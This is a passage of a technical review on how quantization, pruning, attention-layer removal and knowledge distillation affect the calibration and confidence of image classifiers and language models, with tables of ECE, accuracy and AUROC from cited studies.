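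Ayadi and colleagues measured calibration with a Brier score for each token, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and a target of 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. The results only partly support a peak at 4 bits. Four-bit models often matched or beat the 16-bit ones, but at sampling temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which make word choice more random, 3-bit models had the best Brier scores for a given total size.

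These Brier scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how the reference answer is worded. Suppose the reference answer starts with "Mozart" and a model puts all its probability on "Wolfgang". Its score for that token is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens scores about 1, which is better, although its prediction contains no information about the answer. A confident model can therefore score poorly for a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. This could make larger models look worse calibrated than they are, or make heavy quantization look helpful because it lowers confidence.

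### Do these results contradict the studies of overconfidence?

Ayadi and colleagues recommend 4-bit models as the most reliable for the memory they use, while several studies found worse calibration at 4 bits. Both can be true because most of those studies compared a quantized model with its own original, not with a model that has fewer parameters but takes up the same memory.

In results from Khan and colleagues, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.750, lower than the original's 0.777 but higher than the 0.687 of Qwen3-0.6B at 16 bits. The 4-bit model nominally needs about 7 billion bits, including its scales, against 10 billion for the smaller model. The real sizes are closer because they left the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) at 16 bits. Quantization therefore did some harm to discrimination, but the larger 4-bit model was still the better choice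 for its size.

The 4-bit model is worse calibrated, however. Its ECE is 28.4%, compared with 24.0% for the same model before quantization and 18.2% for the smaller model. Most of the gap to the smaller model existed before quantization, because the larger original was already more overconfident. A larger model at lower precision can therefore be more accurate and better at ranking its answers, yet give less accurate probabilities.

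The choice of comparison doesn't fully explain the conflict. For instance, Ayadi and colleagues found that some 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B had a higher AUROC than the original model on questions with typing errors. Quantizing to 4 bits therefore doesn't always weaken discrimination, which fits the mixed results for individual models.

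## Does pruning make networks overconfident?

Pruning can make a network overconfident or severely underconfident, but it can also improve calibration or leave it unchanged. The effect depends largely on whether the network is trained further after pruning. In the main study of networks trained with most of their weights missing, a large image classifier became more overconfident. Classifiers pruned after training and then trained a little more have mostly stayed as well calibrated as before. The pruned language models in this section had no further training, and their confidence rose in some cases and fell in others.

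Most of these studies report accuracy and ECE but not average confidence, so it is often unclear whether ECE rose because confidence went up or because accuracy went down. The published figures still give a range for average confidence, because it differs from accuracy by at most the ECE. A model with 80% accuracy and an ECE of 10% has an average confidence between 70% and 90%. The average is exactly 90% if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, and exactly 70% if it is underconfident at every level.

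### Training a sparse network from the start

Sparse training keeps most of a network's weights at zero throughout training, which saves memory and computation both then and afterwards. The set of active weights changes along the way. RigL, a popular method, regularly removes the active weights closest to zero and activates others with large gradients, where a small change would reduce the loss most.

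In *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how sparse training affects calibration. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with SET, an older sparse training method. The row for 0% sparsity shows a dense network, which has all its weights.

| Sparsity | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 10.6% |
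| 90% | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| 95% | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 8.7% |

(The published table labels both sets of results CIFAR-100, but its caption names both datasets, and the lower errors match other results on CIFAR-10.)

On CIFAR-100, ECE was about 50% higher at 90% sparsity than in the dense network. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it rose by less than a point up to 95% sparsity. Lei and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy for CIFAR-100, and the plots show that the sparse network's higher ECE was due to overconfidence.

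The low ECE at 99% sparsity is not a real recovery, because accuracy also fell. With RigL on CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped from 70.9% at 95% sparsity to 65.6% at 99%. It then fell to 41.7% at 99.7% sparsity and 23.5% at 99.9%, and ECE rose again. Calibration was therefore worst at around 95% sparsity, the range a developer would most want to use because the network has lost most of its weights but little of its accuracy.

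Lei and colleagues explain this curve by comparing sparse networks with dense networks of different sizes. At 95% sparsity, a network can still learn complex patterns, but the missing connections block many of the paths training could take, so training may settle on a poor solution. At 99%, the network is more like a shallow one, which learns less and is better calibrated. A new training method based on this explanation lowered ECE, but they left a quantitative test of the comparison to future work.

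A smaller network, Wide-ResNet-22-2, gave the opposite result. The table shows both networks after training with RigL on CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | Wide-ResNet accuracy | Wide-ResNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.0% | 4.2% | 93.1% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 4.4% | 92.3% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 93.2% | 5.0% | 91.0% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 91.3% | 5.7% | 83.8% | 1.5% |

If both networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, both became less confident between 80% and 99% sparsity. ResNet-50's confidence fell by about 1 point and its accuracy by 3, so it became more overconfident. The Wide-ResNet's confidence fell by 11 points and its accuracy by 9, so it became less overconfident.

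The difference fits the suggestion by Guo and colleagues that a network becomes overconfident once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly. A small network with only 1% of its weights left probably can't reach that accuracy, although Lei and colleagues don't report its training accuracy. The comparison starts at 80% sparsity, so it doesn't show whether the sparse Wide-ResNet was better or worse calibrated than a dense one.

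The earlier account of compression as noise or a change of scale does not apply directly to a network that is trained sparse, because there is no original network whose margins could change. The sparse network learns its own margins, and the question is whether training under the sparsity constraint makes them worse.

### Pruning a trained image classifier

Pruning more often starts with a trained dense network. The developer removes the least important weights and then usually trains the network a little longer (fine-tuning) to recover lost accuracy.

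In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG and ResNet networks, two older families. They removed individual weights, filters or channels. A filter is a small set of weights that looks for one pattern across an image, and a channel is the resulting map of where that pattern occurs. They pruned each network at ratios from 10% to 70%, fine-tuned it for 40 epochs (passes through the training images), and repeated each experiment three times.

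| Part removed | Networks | Pruning ratios with ECE similar to or below the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights closest to zero | VGG-19, PreResNet-110 | All ratios up to 70% |
| Filters with the smallest weights | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | Up to 50% |
| Channels with the smallest scaling factors | VGG-19, ResNet-164 | Up to 40% for VGG-19 and 50% for ResNet-164 |

In Mitra and colleagues' benchmark, removing individual weights lowered ECE at every ratio. Removing filters or channels eventually raised ECE above the original network's, but not by much. They published the ECE values only as curves, so it is hard to say how much calibration improved.

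In the filter tests, the pruning ratios overstate how much of the network was removed. For ResNet-110, the ratio covers only the filters in the first layer of each block in the first of the network's three stages. In the standard design, that stage holds about 5% of all the weights, because the later stages have many more filters per layer. Removing 70% of the chosen filters would remove less than 4% of the network's weights. The results for pruning individual weights are a better test, because that ratio covers all the convolutional layers.

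The improvement may come partly from the fine-tuning. Only the pruned networks trained for the extra 40 epochs, and their ECE was already below the original network's at a pruning ratio of 10%. Removing the smallest tenth of the weights should barely change a network's outputs, so at that ratio the extra training is the more likely cause. Fine-tuning the unpruned network for the same 40 epochs would show how much of the improvement comes from pruning.

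Other work also suggests that moderate pruning can help. According to Mitra and colleagues, Sun, Xiong and Liang found in 2021 that sparsity of up to 20% improved the calibration of two small networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Lei and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Chen and colleagues from 2022. At 79% sparsity, "lottery tickets" were better calibrated than dense networks, but networks trained sparse from the start were not. To find a lottery ticket, a researcher trains a dense network, prunes it, returns the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trains it again, usually repeating the process several times.

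Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to how each network reaches its final sparsity. A lottery ticket starts dense and trains again after every round of pruning, so it has more time and freedom to find good weights than a network that trains with most of its connections missing from the start. This explanation is plausible, but lottery tickets also receive much more training in total, which could itself affect calibration.

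*Calibrate and Prune* (2020), by Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, uses calibration of a network's predictions to find more reliable lottery tickets. According to Lei and colleagues, this study and the one by Chen and colleagues show that pruning affects measures of uncertainty more than it affects accuracy. A network that is well calibrated at one sparsity may therefore be poorly calibrated at a higher one, even if its accuracy hasn't dropped.

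Fine-tuning makes these results hard to compare with those for quantization. Removing weights adds errors to the logits, as rounding does, but further training can then correct the errors and change the scale of the margins, so the final confidence reflects both steps. Studies that prune a model without retraining it isolate the effect of removing weights.

### Removing attention layers from language models

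*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) covers five language models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each block of these models has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately. The researchers removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers and kept all the feed-forward layers.

They removed the attention layers that changed their input least. To find them, they ran eight passages of web text through each model and compared every attention layer's input with its output, using cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction). Most of the layers they removed were in the later part of the model. They kept the feed-forward layers because earlier work had found that removing them hurt accuracy much more. In one such test, removing four feed-forward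 layers cut Mistral's accuracy on MMLU from over 60% to under 30%, while removing 12 attention layers left it above 60%.

The eight test sets cover three kinds of task. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions. In BoolQ and RTE, the model judges whether a statement is true given a text. In TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, it classifies a tweet or film review as positive or negative, with "neutral" as a third option for tweets. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, both in percent, for seven of the 40 combinations of model and test set.

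| Model and test set | Original | 4 removed | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.9 / 7.7 | 80.4 / 8.3 | 79.8 / 8.9 | 76.1 / 10.7 | 59.2 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Easy | 81.5 / 7.6 | 81.6 / 7.2 | 80.6 / 7.6 | 78.1 / 9.2 | 56.4 / 23.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, BoolQ | 77.7 / 2.9 | 77.9 / 3.8 | 76.5 / 7.1 | 74.7 / 7.3 | 64.6 / 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 85.8 / 22.6 | 74.7 / 10.4 | 80.3 / 16.4 | 81.5 / 14.5 | 50.0 / 27.5 |
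| Llama-3-8B, TweetEval | 52.0 / 9.8 | 55.8 / 2.4 | 62.4 / 8.2 | 39.8 / 26.5 | 35.0 / 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, SST-2 | 89.9 / 8.8 | 90.1 / 5.4 | 88.4 / 3.7 | 90.0 / 3.9 | 50.9 / 46.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, TweetEval | 65.0 / 29.6 | 58.7 / 35.7 | 64.4 / 28.0 | 63.4 / 13.1 | 60.8 / 3.1 |

With eight layers removed, accuracy fell by less than 6 points in most of the 40 combinations. ECE was higher than the original model's in 22, lower in 17 and the same in one. With 16 layers removed, ECE was higher in 31, but many of the models had also lost much of their accuracy. The claim in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* that calibration often degrades while accuracy stays high is therefore true of particular cases, such as Llama-2 on BoolQ, but not of most models with eight layers removed.

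Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. RTE has only 277 questions with two options each, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 5%. Llama-3's ECE on RTE varied between 3% and 9% as layers were removed, which is weak evidence about its true calibration.

### Did confidence change, or accuracy?

On the science questions, most of the added calibration error came from lost accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 43.4% to 36.5% with 16 layers removed, and its ECE rose from 36.6% to 43.6%. A model choosing among four options is always at least 25% confident, so an ECE this large must be mostly overconfidence. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 80% before and after pruning. The other four models lost 13 to 19 points of accuracy on this test but only about 3 to 6 points of confidence. Noise on the margins would have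 a similar effect, since it changes answers without lowering average confidence much.

On film reviews, ECE sometimes fell because accuracy did. Before pruning, Mistral got 85.8% of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews right, with an ECE of 22.6%. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence could account for at most 14 points of the ECE, and the model was probably underconfident almost everywhere. If so, subtracting ECE from accuracy gives its average confidence, about 63%. The same subtraction gives 62% to 65% after each of the first nine removals, although accuracy ranged from 74% to 86%. Average confidence seems to have barely changed while accuracy moved towards it and then away again.

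Accuracy and calibration can therefore move in opposite directions. Removing a single attention layer from Llama-2 raised its accuracy on the same reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%, but also raised its ECE from 8.0% to 19.2%. The pruned model classifies the reviews more accurately but is underconfident.

Such large swings in accuracy probably come from a shift in the model's preference for one label. With two options, 63% confidence means a margin of only about 0.5, so a small push towards "positive" or "negative" on every review can flip many answers. This push moves all the predictions in the same direction, unlike random noise or a change of scale. Llama-2 on SST-2 looks like an extreme case. Its accuracy was exactly 49.1% in 15 of its 16 pruned versions, which suggests it gave every review the same label. Its ECE rose from 30.7% with one layer removed to 39.1% with 16, so here the model did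 become more confident without becoming more accurate.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* offers other explanations for the swings but tests none of them. One is answer length. The probability of a long answer combines many tokens, so errors in individual tokens may average out, whereas a one-word label depends on only one or two tokens. Accuracy and ECE did fluctuate more on test sets with short labels, except that accuracy showed no such swings on BoolQ, which also has one-word answers. Large margins may explain this exception, since the original Mistral and Llama-3 models had an average confidence of at least 76% on BoolQ. But small margins can't explain every swing, because Qwen3's accuracy on tweets also swung even though its confidence was high.

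Another hypothesis is that pruning removes attention heads that matter for confidence but not for accuracy. The results for Llama-2 on BoolQ fit this best. With 11 layers removed, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, but ECE tripled from 2.9% to 8.7%. With 15 removed, ECE was 1.8%, better than the original model's, but accuracy was 9 points lower than the original. If the model was underconfident in both cases, its average confidence was about 67% each time, which would mean that confidence dropped first and accuracy later fell to nearly the same level.

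Pruning can improve calibration by lowering confidence. On TweetEval, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost only 4 points of accuracy with 16 layers removed, while its ECE fell from 29.6% to 3.1%. The original model was almost certainly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 95%. The pruned model's average must lie between 58% and 64%, close to its accuracy of 61%. The researchers suggest that pruning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering both. On this test set, the fall in confidence accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. They also suggest that lower confidence leaves the answers in fewer groups when they are sorted by confidence, but this could reduce the measured ECE merely by hiding errors that cancel out within a group.

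The improvement did not last on every test. On SST-2, the same model's ECE fell from 8.8% to 2.3% with 13 layers removed, with no loss of accuracy. Removing three more layers cut its accuracy from 89.9% to 50.9% and raised its ECE to 46.1%, so it was about 97% confident while doing no better than chance. The damage also doesn't always increase as more layers are removed. On Rotten Tomatoes, this model was less accurate and worse calibrated with eight layers removed than with 13. A developer can't safely infer the calibration of one pruned version from that of another with a few more or fewer layers.

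### Deleting the top layers

Deleting whole layers from the top of a model can lower confidence much further. Khan and Tiwari did this without retraining to Laya, the 28-layer model that chooses among named options. On the 1,494 synthetic items, the original model had an accuracy of 87.3% and an ECE of 5.9%.

| Layers deleted | Accuracy | Answers changed | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
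| Top 2 | 87.3% | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Top 4 | 87.5% | 0.4% | +0.3 |
| Top 6 | 87.2% | 0.7% | +33.3 |
| Top 8 | 86.9% | 2.4% | +49.7 |
| Top 10 | 85.5% | 5.1% | +53.7 |
| Top 14 | 43.3% | 56.1% | +14.3 |
| Middle 4 | 60.6% | 38.0% | +5.9 |
| Bottom 1 | 29.9% | 70.3% | +3.1 |
| Bottom 4 | 28.8% | 72.8% | −0.8 |

Deleting the first four layers had almost no effect on answers or calibration. Deleting two more changed hardly any answers but raised ECE by 33 points. With eight deleted, ECE was about 56% and accuracy was 87%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 13 points of the ECE, so most of it must come from underconfidence, although the usual warning about compressed models is that they are overconfident.

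If Laya was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 48% with six layers deleted, 31% with eight and 26% with ten. Giving every option the same probability would produce an average confidence of 21% to 27% on these items, most of which have three or twelve options. The probabilities would therefore have been nearly equal with ten layers deleted, yet the option with the highest probability was still right 85% of the time.

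When a system refers doubtful cases to a person, underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it can make the system useless. At an 80% confidence threshold, the original Laya would handle most cases itself. With eight layers removed, it would refer most of them, although its answers were almost as accurate as before. Khan and Tiwari found, however, that scaling with a single temperature removes most of the calibration error.

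Judging these versions by ECE alone would be badly misleading. The one without its bottom four layers has a slightly lower ECE than the original, but it gets 71% of the answers wrong. The one without its top six layers has a far higher ECE, even though nearly all its answers are intact. ECE is also lower after deleting 14 top layers than after deleting ten, but only because accuracy has fallen towards the model's very low confidence.

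It is unclear why the top layers affect confidence so much more than answers. Laya's lower and middle layers may already determine which option is best, with the top layers mainly widening the gap between it and the others. Removing the top layers would then narrow that gap, while removing a lower layer would disturb the information that every later layer depends on. Khan and Tiwari did not test this directly, but it would explain why deleting only the first layer changed 70% of the answers.

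Fine-tuning on the task seems to make the answers more robust to pruning. Khan and Tiwari also deleted layers from the published version of Laya, which had no training on these tasks and an accuracy of about 74%. Removing the top eight layers changed 8.2% of its answers, compared with 2.4% for the fine-tuned version. Removing ten changed 19.3%, compared with 5.1%. The fine-tuned version's answers probably had wider margins, so pruning changed fewer of them.

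Unlike Laya, which consistently lost confidence, the language models without attention layers became less confident on some tests, stayed the same on others and occasionally became more confident. A single change of scale can't explain these mixed results. Laya also lost entire layers, whereas the language models kept their feed-forward layers, so it is unclear whether deleting whole layers from the top of a language model would also make it underconfident.

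Studies that measure only task performance can't show whether pruning makes networks overconfident. Khan and Tiwari cite FastJEV, which removes about 45% of the depth of another family of decision models without retraining and keeps 94% to 98% of their task scores. Its evaluation did not include calibration. Laya without its top eight layers would also pass a test of task performance alone, because it keeps more than 99% of its accuracy.

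## Does a distilled student inherit its teacher's calibration?

A distilled student often ends up about as confident as its teacher, but it inherits the teacher's calibration only if it is also about as accurate. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. The evidence on language models is harder to interpret because many studies measure the confidence a model states in words, or how concentrated its token probabilities are, rather than the probability of an answer.

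### What the student learns from

The usual training loss combines the true label with the teacher's probabilities, so the student's confidence depends on both. For one training example with true label $y$, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,(-\log q_y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\!\left(p^{(\tau)} \,\|\, q^{(\tau)}\right)$$

Here $q_y$ is the student's probability for the true label, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the teacher. The teacher's probabilities $p^{(\tau)}$ and the student's $q^{(\tau)}$ both come from logits divided by the training temperature $\tau$. Many implementations multiply the second term by $\tau^2$, because softer probabilities produce smaller gradients.

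Suppose a photograph shows a cat that looks a little like a dog. The label assigns 100% to cat, while the teacher assigns 70% to cat, 25% to dog and 5% to lorry. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$, the loss is lowest when the student assigns 73% to cat, 22.5% to dog and 4.5% to lorry. The student learns that a dog is a more plausible mistake than a lorry, and how confident to be.

When a student trains only on the label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between cat and dog grows, so training keeps pushing confidence up. With the teacher's probabilities in the mixture, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln(73/22.5) \approx 1.2$ and rises if the margin grows further. But this limit depends on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher gives 99.9% to cat, its probabilities are almost the same as the label, and the student learns to be nearly certain.

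### Two different temperatures

The training temperature $\tau$ softens the teacher's probabilities during training but does not make the final student less confident. Training divides both networks' logits by $\tau$, so a student that matches the softened probabilities learns the same differences between logits as the teacher. After training, the student runs without this division, so it is as confident as the teacher was before softening.

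To lower the student's confidence, the developer must divide only the teacher's logits. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses both temperatures in this way. The table leaves out the label term and shows the effect for a teacher with logits of 6, 2 and −2 and a student that imitates it perfectly.

| Temperatures | Teacher's top probability during training | Student's confidence in use |
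|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Training temperature of 4 for both networks | 67% | 98% |
| Correction of 1.5 for the teacher only | 93% | 93% |
| Both | 56% | 93% |

### Early studies of image classifiers

Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, asked why larger and more accurate teachers sometimes produce worse students, and suspected that the teachers were overconfident. Temperature scaling, with fitted temperatures of about 1.3 to 1.5, reduced the ECE of their four teachers (34 to 152 layers) on CIFAR-10 from 3.1–3.5% to 1.4–2.1%. Students distilled from the rescaled teachers were more accurate in eight of nine teacher–student pairs, but by at most 0.4 points. The fitted temperature also replaced the original training temperature, so the gain may have come from that change instead of better calibration. They did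 not report the students' ECE.

Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, found that giving the teacher's loss term a heavy weight, which developers often do to transfer more knowledge, left the student "highly uncalibrated". When they divided that term by the number of classes, making it 100 times smaller on CIFAR-100, calibration improved but accuracy fell.

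Even with this smaller teacher term, the student was worse calibrated than the teacher in five of six pairs. In one pair, the teacher had an ECE of 7.3% and the student had an ECE of 13.0%. Distillation still helped that student, which had an ECE of 16.9% when trained without a teacher.

Mixup, which blends two training images and trains the student on both labels, improved calibration more. It lowered the students' ECE to between 4.2% and 5.1%, below the teacher's in every pair. Overconfidence almost disappeared, so most of the remaining error was probably underconfidence. The teacher received only the original images, and Mishra and colleagues did not include a student trained with mixup but no teacher in their main comparison. Mixup alone may therefore account for much of the improvement.

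### Correcting the teacher before distillation

Kim and colleagues first tested whether the teacher's calibration was linked to the student's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they trained two small classifiers, WRN-16-2 and ShuffleNetV2, with each of 17 teachers. They measured the teachers' calibration with adaptive calibration error, which uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the predicted one, and sorts them into groups of equal size. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% of the variation in accuracy for WRN-16-2 and 90% for ShuffleNetV2, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%.

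Teachers differ in many ways besides calibration, so this correlation does not show that calibration causes the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore tested this more directly by dividing each teacher's logits by 1.5, which left its answers unchanged. They used the same value for every teacher instead of fitting one, and found that values between 1.5 and 3 also helped.

Their explanation starts from the idea that an overconfident teacher's output is a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the bare label. If the label makes up a share $k$ of that mixture, its total weight in the loss rises from $1-\lambda$ to

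$$1-\lambda+\lambda k$$

and the weight on the calibrated probabilities falls to $\lambda(1-k)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the label's weight rises from 10% to 55%. The developer meant the student to learn mostly from the teacher, but it learns mostly from the label. This assumes that the teacher's top answer is right, which is reasonable for images the teacher has trained on.

In the standard CIFAR-100 tests, the correction raised student accuracy in 10 of 11 teacher-student pairs, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues used a training temperature of 4 for these tests and gave the teacher 90% of the weight. For ImageNet, they used a temperature of 1 and equal weights. The table gives accuracy for five of the pairs.

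| Teacher and student | Dataset | Student without teacher | Ordinary distillation | Corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| VGG13, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 64.6% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ResNet34, ResNet18 | ImageNet | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet50, MobileNetV1 | ImageNet | 68.9% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

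In the last pair, the student did slightly worse with ordinary distillation than without a teacher, and the correction turned this loss into a gain of almost 3 points. The correction also improved three object detectors by 0.7 to 1.8 points of average precision.

Kim and colleagues reported the calibration of both teacher and student for two pairs. They split ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The first minus the second equals average confidence minus accuracy, and the confidence columns below are calculated from this difference.

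| Pair | Teacher accuracy | Teacher confidence | Teacher ECE | Student accuracy | Student confidence | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 75.6% | 86.8% | 11.2% | 75.3% | 86.5% | 11.1% |
| Same, corrected teacher | 75.6% | 77.5% | 3.0% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 3.6% |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | 79.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% | 72.7% | 89.6% | 16.9% |
| Same, corrected teacher | 79.4% | 78.8% | 2.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 8.7% |

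With ordinary distillation, both students' average confidence was within a percentage point of their teacher's. WRN-16-2 was also about as accurate as its teacher, so it had almost the same ECE. ShuffleNetV1 was nearly 7 points less accurate, and its ECE was nearly 8 points higher. Correcting the teacher's calibration reduced both students' overconfidence, but a well-calibrated teacher is not enough when the student is much less accurate. ShuffleNetV1 still had an ECE of 8.7% after learning from a teacher with an ECE of 2.9%.

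Better calibration may not be what raised the students' accuracy. Dividing by 1.5 made ResNet32x4 slightly underconfident and raised its adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, but its student still became more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher offsets the certainty of the labels. The benefit may therefore come from softer probabilities, whether or not they are better calibrated.

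Later results also suggest that calibration can carry over to a student that performs well. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) combines distillation with mixup on CIFAR-100. The student of a well-calibrated ConvNeXt-Large closely matched its teacher's accuracy and calibration. The student of an overconfident ResNet152V2 was better calibrated than its teacher, which fits the earlier results with mixup.

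A student's calibration also depends on its model type. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) covers the distillation of large models for tabular data on 153 datasets. Students built from decision trees had an average ECE within about 1 point of the teacher's, while small neural networks tended to be 2 to 4 points worse. Each configuration had only one run, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single dataset.

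### On-policy distillation

A language model can learn from answers that its teacher wrote, but it then gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by using the student's answers. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual loss for an answer with tokens $t = 1, \dots, n$ is

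$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

where $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $t$. The order is the reverse of the classifier loss above. This version is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely, so it pushes the student to abandon alternatives that the teacher rules out.

The teacher may be a larger model, as in ordinary compression. In a newer variant, self-distillation, the same network is both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given extra information with the question, such as a worked solution. Self-distillation makes a model more capable but not smaller. It is still relevant to compression because it isolates the effect of imitating a teacher that has more information.

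### Why an informed teacher can mislead its student

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of imitation teaches the student unwarranted certainty. They studied the confidence that models state in words, not token probabilities.

Suppose the teacher can see a worked solution and answers a certain kind of chemistry question correctly 95% of the time, so a stated confidence of 95% is calibrated. The student sees no solution and answers only 60% correctly. If it copies the teacher's 95%, it is overconfident by 35 points, and its Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.24 if it stated 60%.

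Zhang and colleagues write the student's chance of success on question $x$ as $\mu(x)$, and the teacher's chance with extra information $z$ as $\mu_T(x,z)$. They prove that the question alone does not determine $\mu_T(x,z)$. The student's best estimate under squared error is the average of $\mu_T(x,z)$ over the possible values of $z$, which equals $\mu(x)$.

This result also shows that extra information does not have to cause overconfidence. If the information only revealed whether the student's answer is right, the teacher would be 100% confident in 60 of 100 answers and 0% confident in the other 40, so its average confidence would be the correct 60%. The bias in the example arises because developers choose information that helps, such as correct solutions or successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues prove that with such a selection, the teacher's average chance of success is higher than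 the student's.

They also prove that useful information makes the teacher's reasoning less varied:

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

Here $A$ is the reasoning, $X$ the question and $Z$ the extra information. $H$ is entropy, which measures how varied the reasoning is, and $I$ is how much $Z$ reveals about $A$. A student that imitates the teacher will tend to concentrate its probabilities too, but this alone does not make it overconfident, because it may also have learned to answer more accurately.

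*Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar effect in token probabilities. A student whose teacher had extra information kept a low entropy of about 0.25 and concentrated probability on a narrow set of tokens. Filtering out too much of the difference between teacher and student instead led to high entropy and short answers. Low entropy is only indirect evidence of overconfidence because it does not measure how often the answers are right.

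### Using the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence. For each training question, the student makes $K$ attempts and a program checks which are right. The share of right answers becomes the confidence target:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{\text{number of right answers}}{K}$$

The training program replaces the confidence stated in the student's answer, and in the solution that the teacher sees, with this number. Distillation then continues as before. If the student in the example gets five of eight attempts right, its target is 62.5% instead of roughly 95%. With eight attempts, the target for a single question has a standard error of 17 percentage points, but these errors largely average out over many questions. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 attempts and found that 8 were enough to remove most of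 the overconfidence. Accuracy did not depend on the number of attempts.

Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct were tested on chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing the right software tool. The table covers SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees an expert's demonstration. Each cell gives accuracy, average stated confidence and expected calibration error (ECE), all in percent.

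| Model and task | Original model | SDFT | SDFT with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, chemistry | 31.0 / 89.7 / 58.7 | 49.1 / 97.2 / 48.6 | 50.0 / 38.2 / 26.6 |
| Qwen3, tools | 64.7 / 97.1 / 32.4 | 67.6 / 99.6 / 32.1 | 70.6 / 69.9 / 22.8 |
| Olmo-3, chemistry | 33.8 / 83.1 / 49.2 | 45.2 / 88.2 / 42.9 | 44.8 / 52.9 / 17.6 |
| Olmo-3, tools | 54.4 / 91.1 / 36.7 | 67.6 / 98.1 / 30.4 | 72.1 / 89.1 / 17.7 |

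SDFT raised confidence in all four cases, as the argument implies. Accuracy rose more than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed in every case, and ECE fell too. These figures, from Zhang and colleagues, contradict their conclusion that SDFT made overconfidence worse. SDPO, a method that gives the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts, also narrowed the gap and lowered ECE. The original models were so overconfident that training on even a biased target improved their calibration.

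The evidence of harm is stronger for discrimination, which Zhang and colleagues measured with a stricter version of AUROC that counts ties as failures. For Qwen3 on the tool tasks, SDFT lowered this score from 40% to 9%, because the model stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. The fix raised it to 56%. But SDFT improved the score in two of the four cases.

The fix lowered ECE in every case with little or no loss of accuracy, but it did not make the models well calibrated. On the tool tasks, Qwen3's average confidence came within one percentage point of its accuracy, yet its ECE was still 22.8%, so it must have been overconfident in some groups of answers and underconfident in others. Part of that ECE may be sampling error. The tool accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test of only 68 tasks, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model could have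 an ECE of around 10%.

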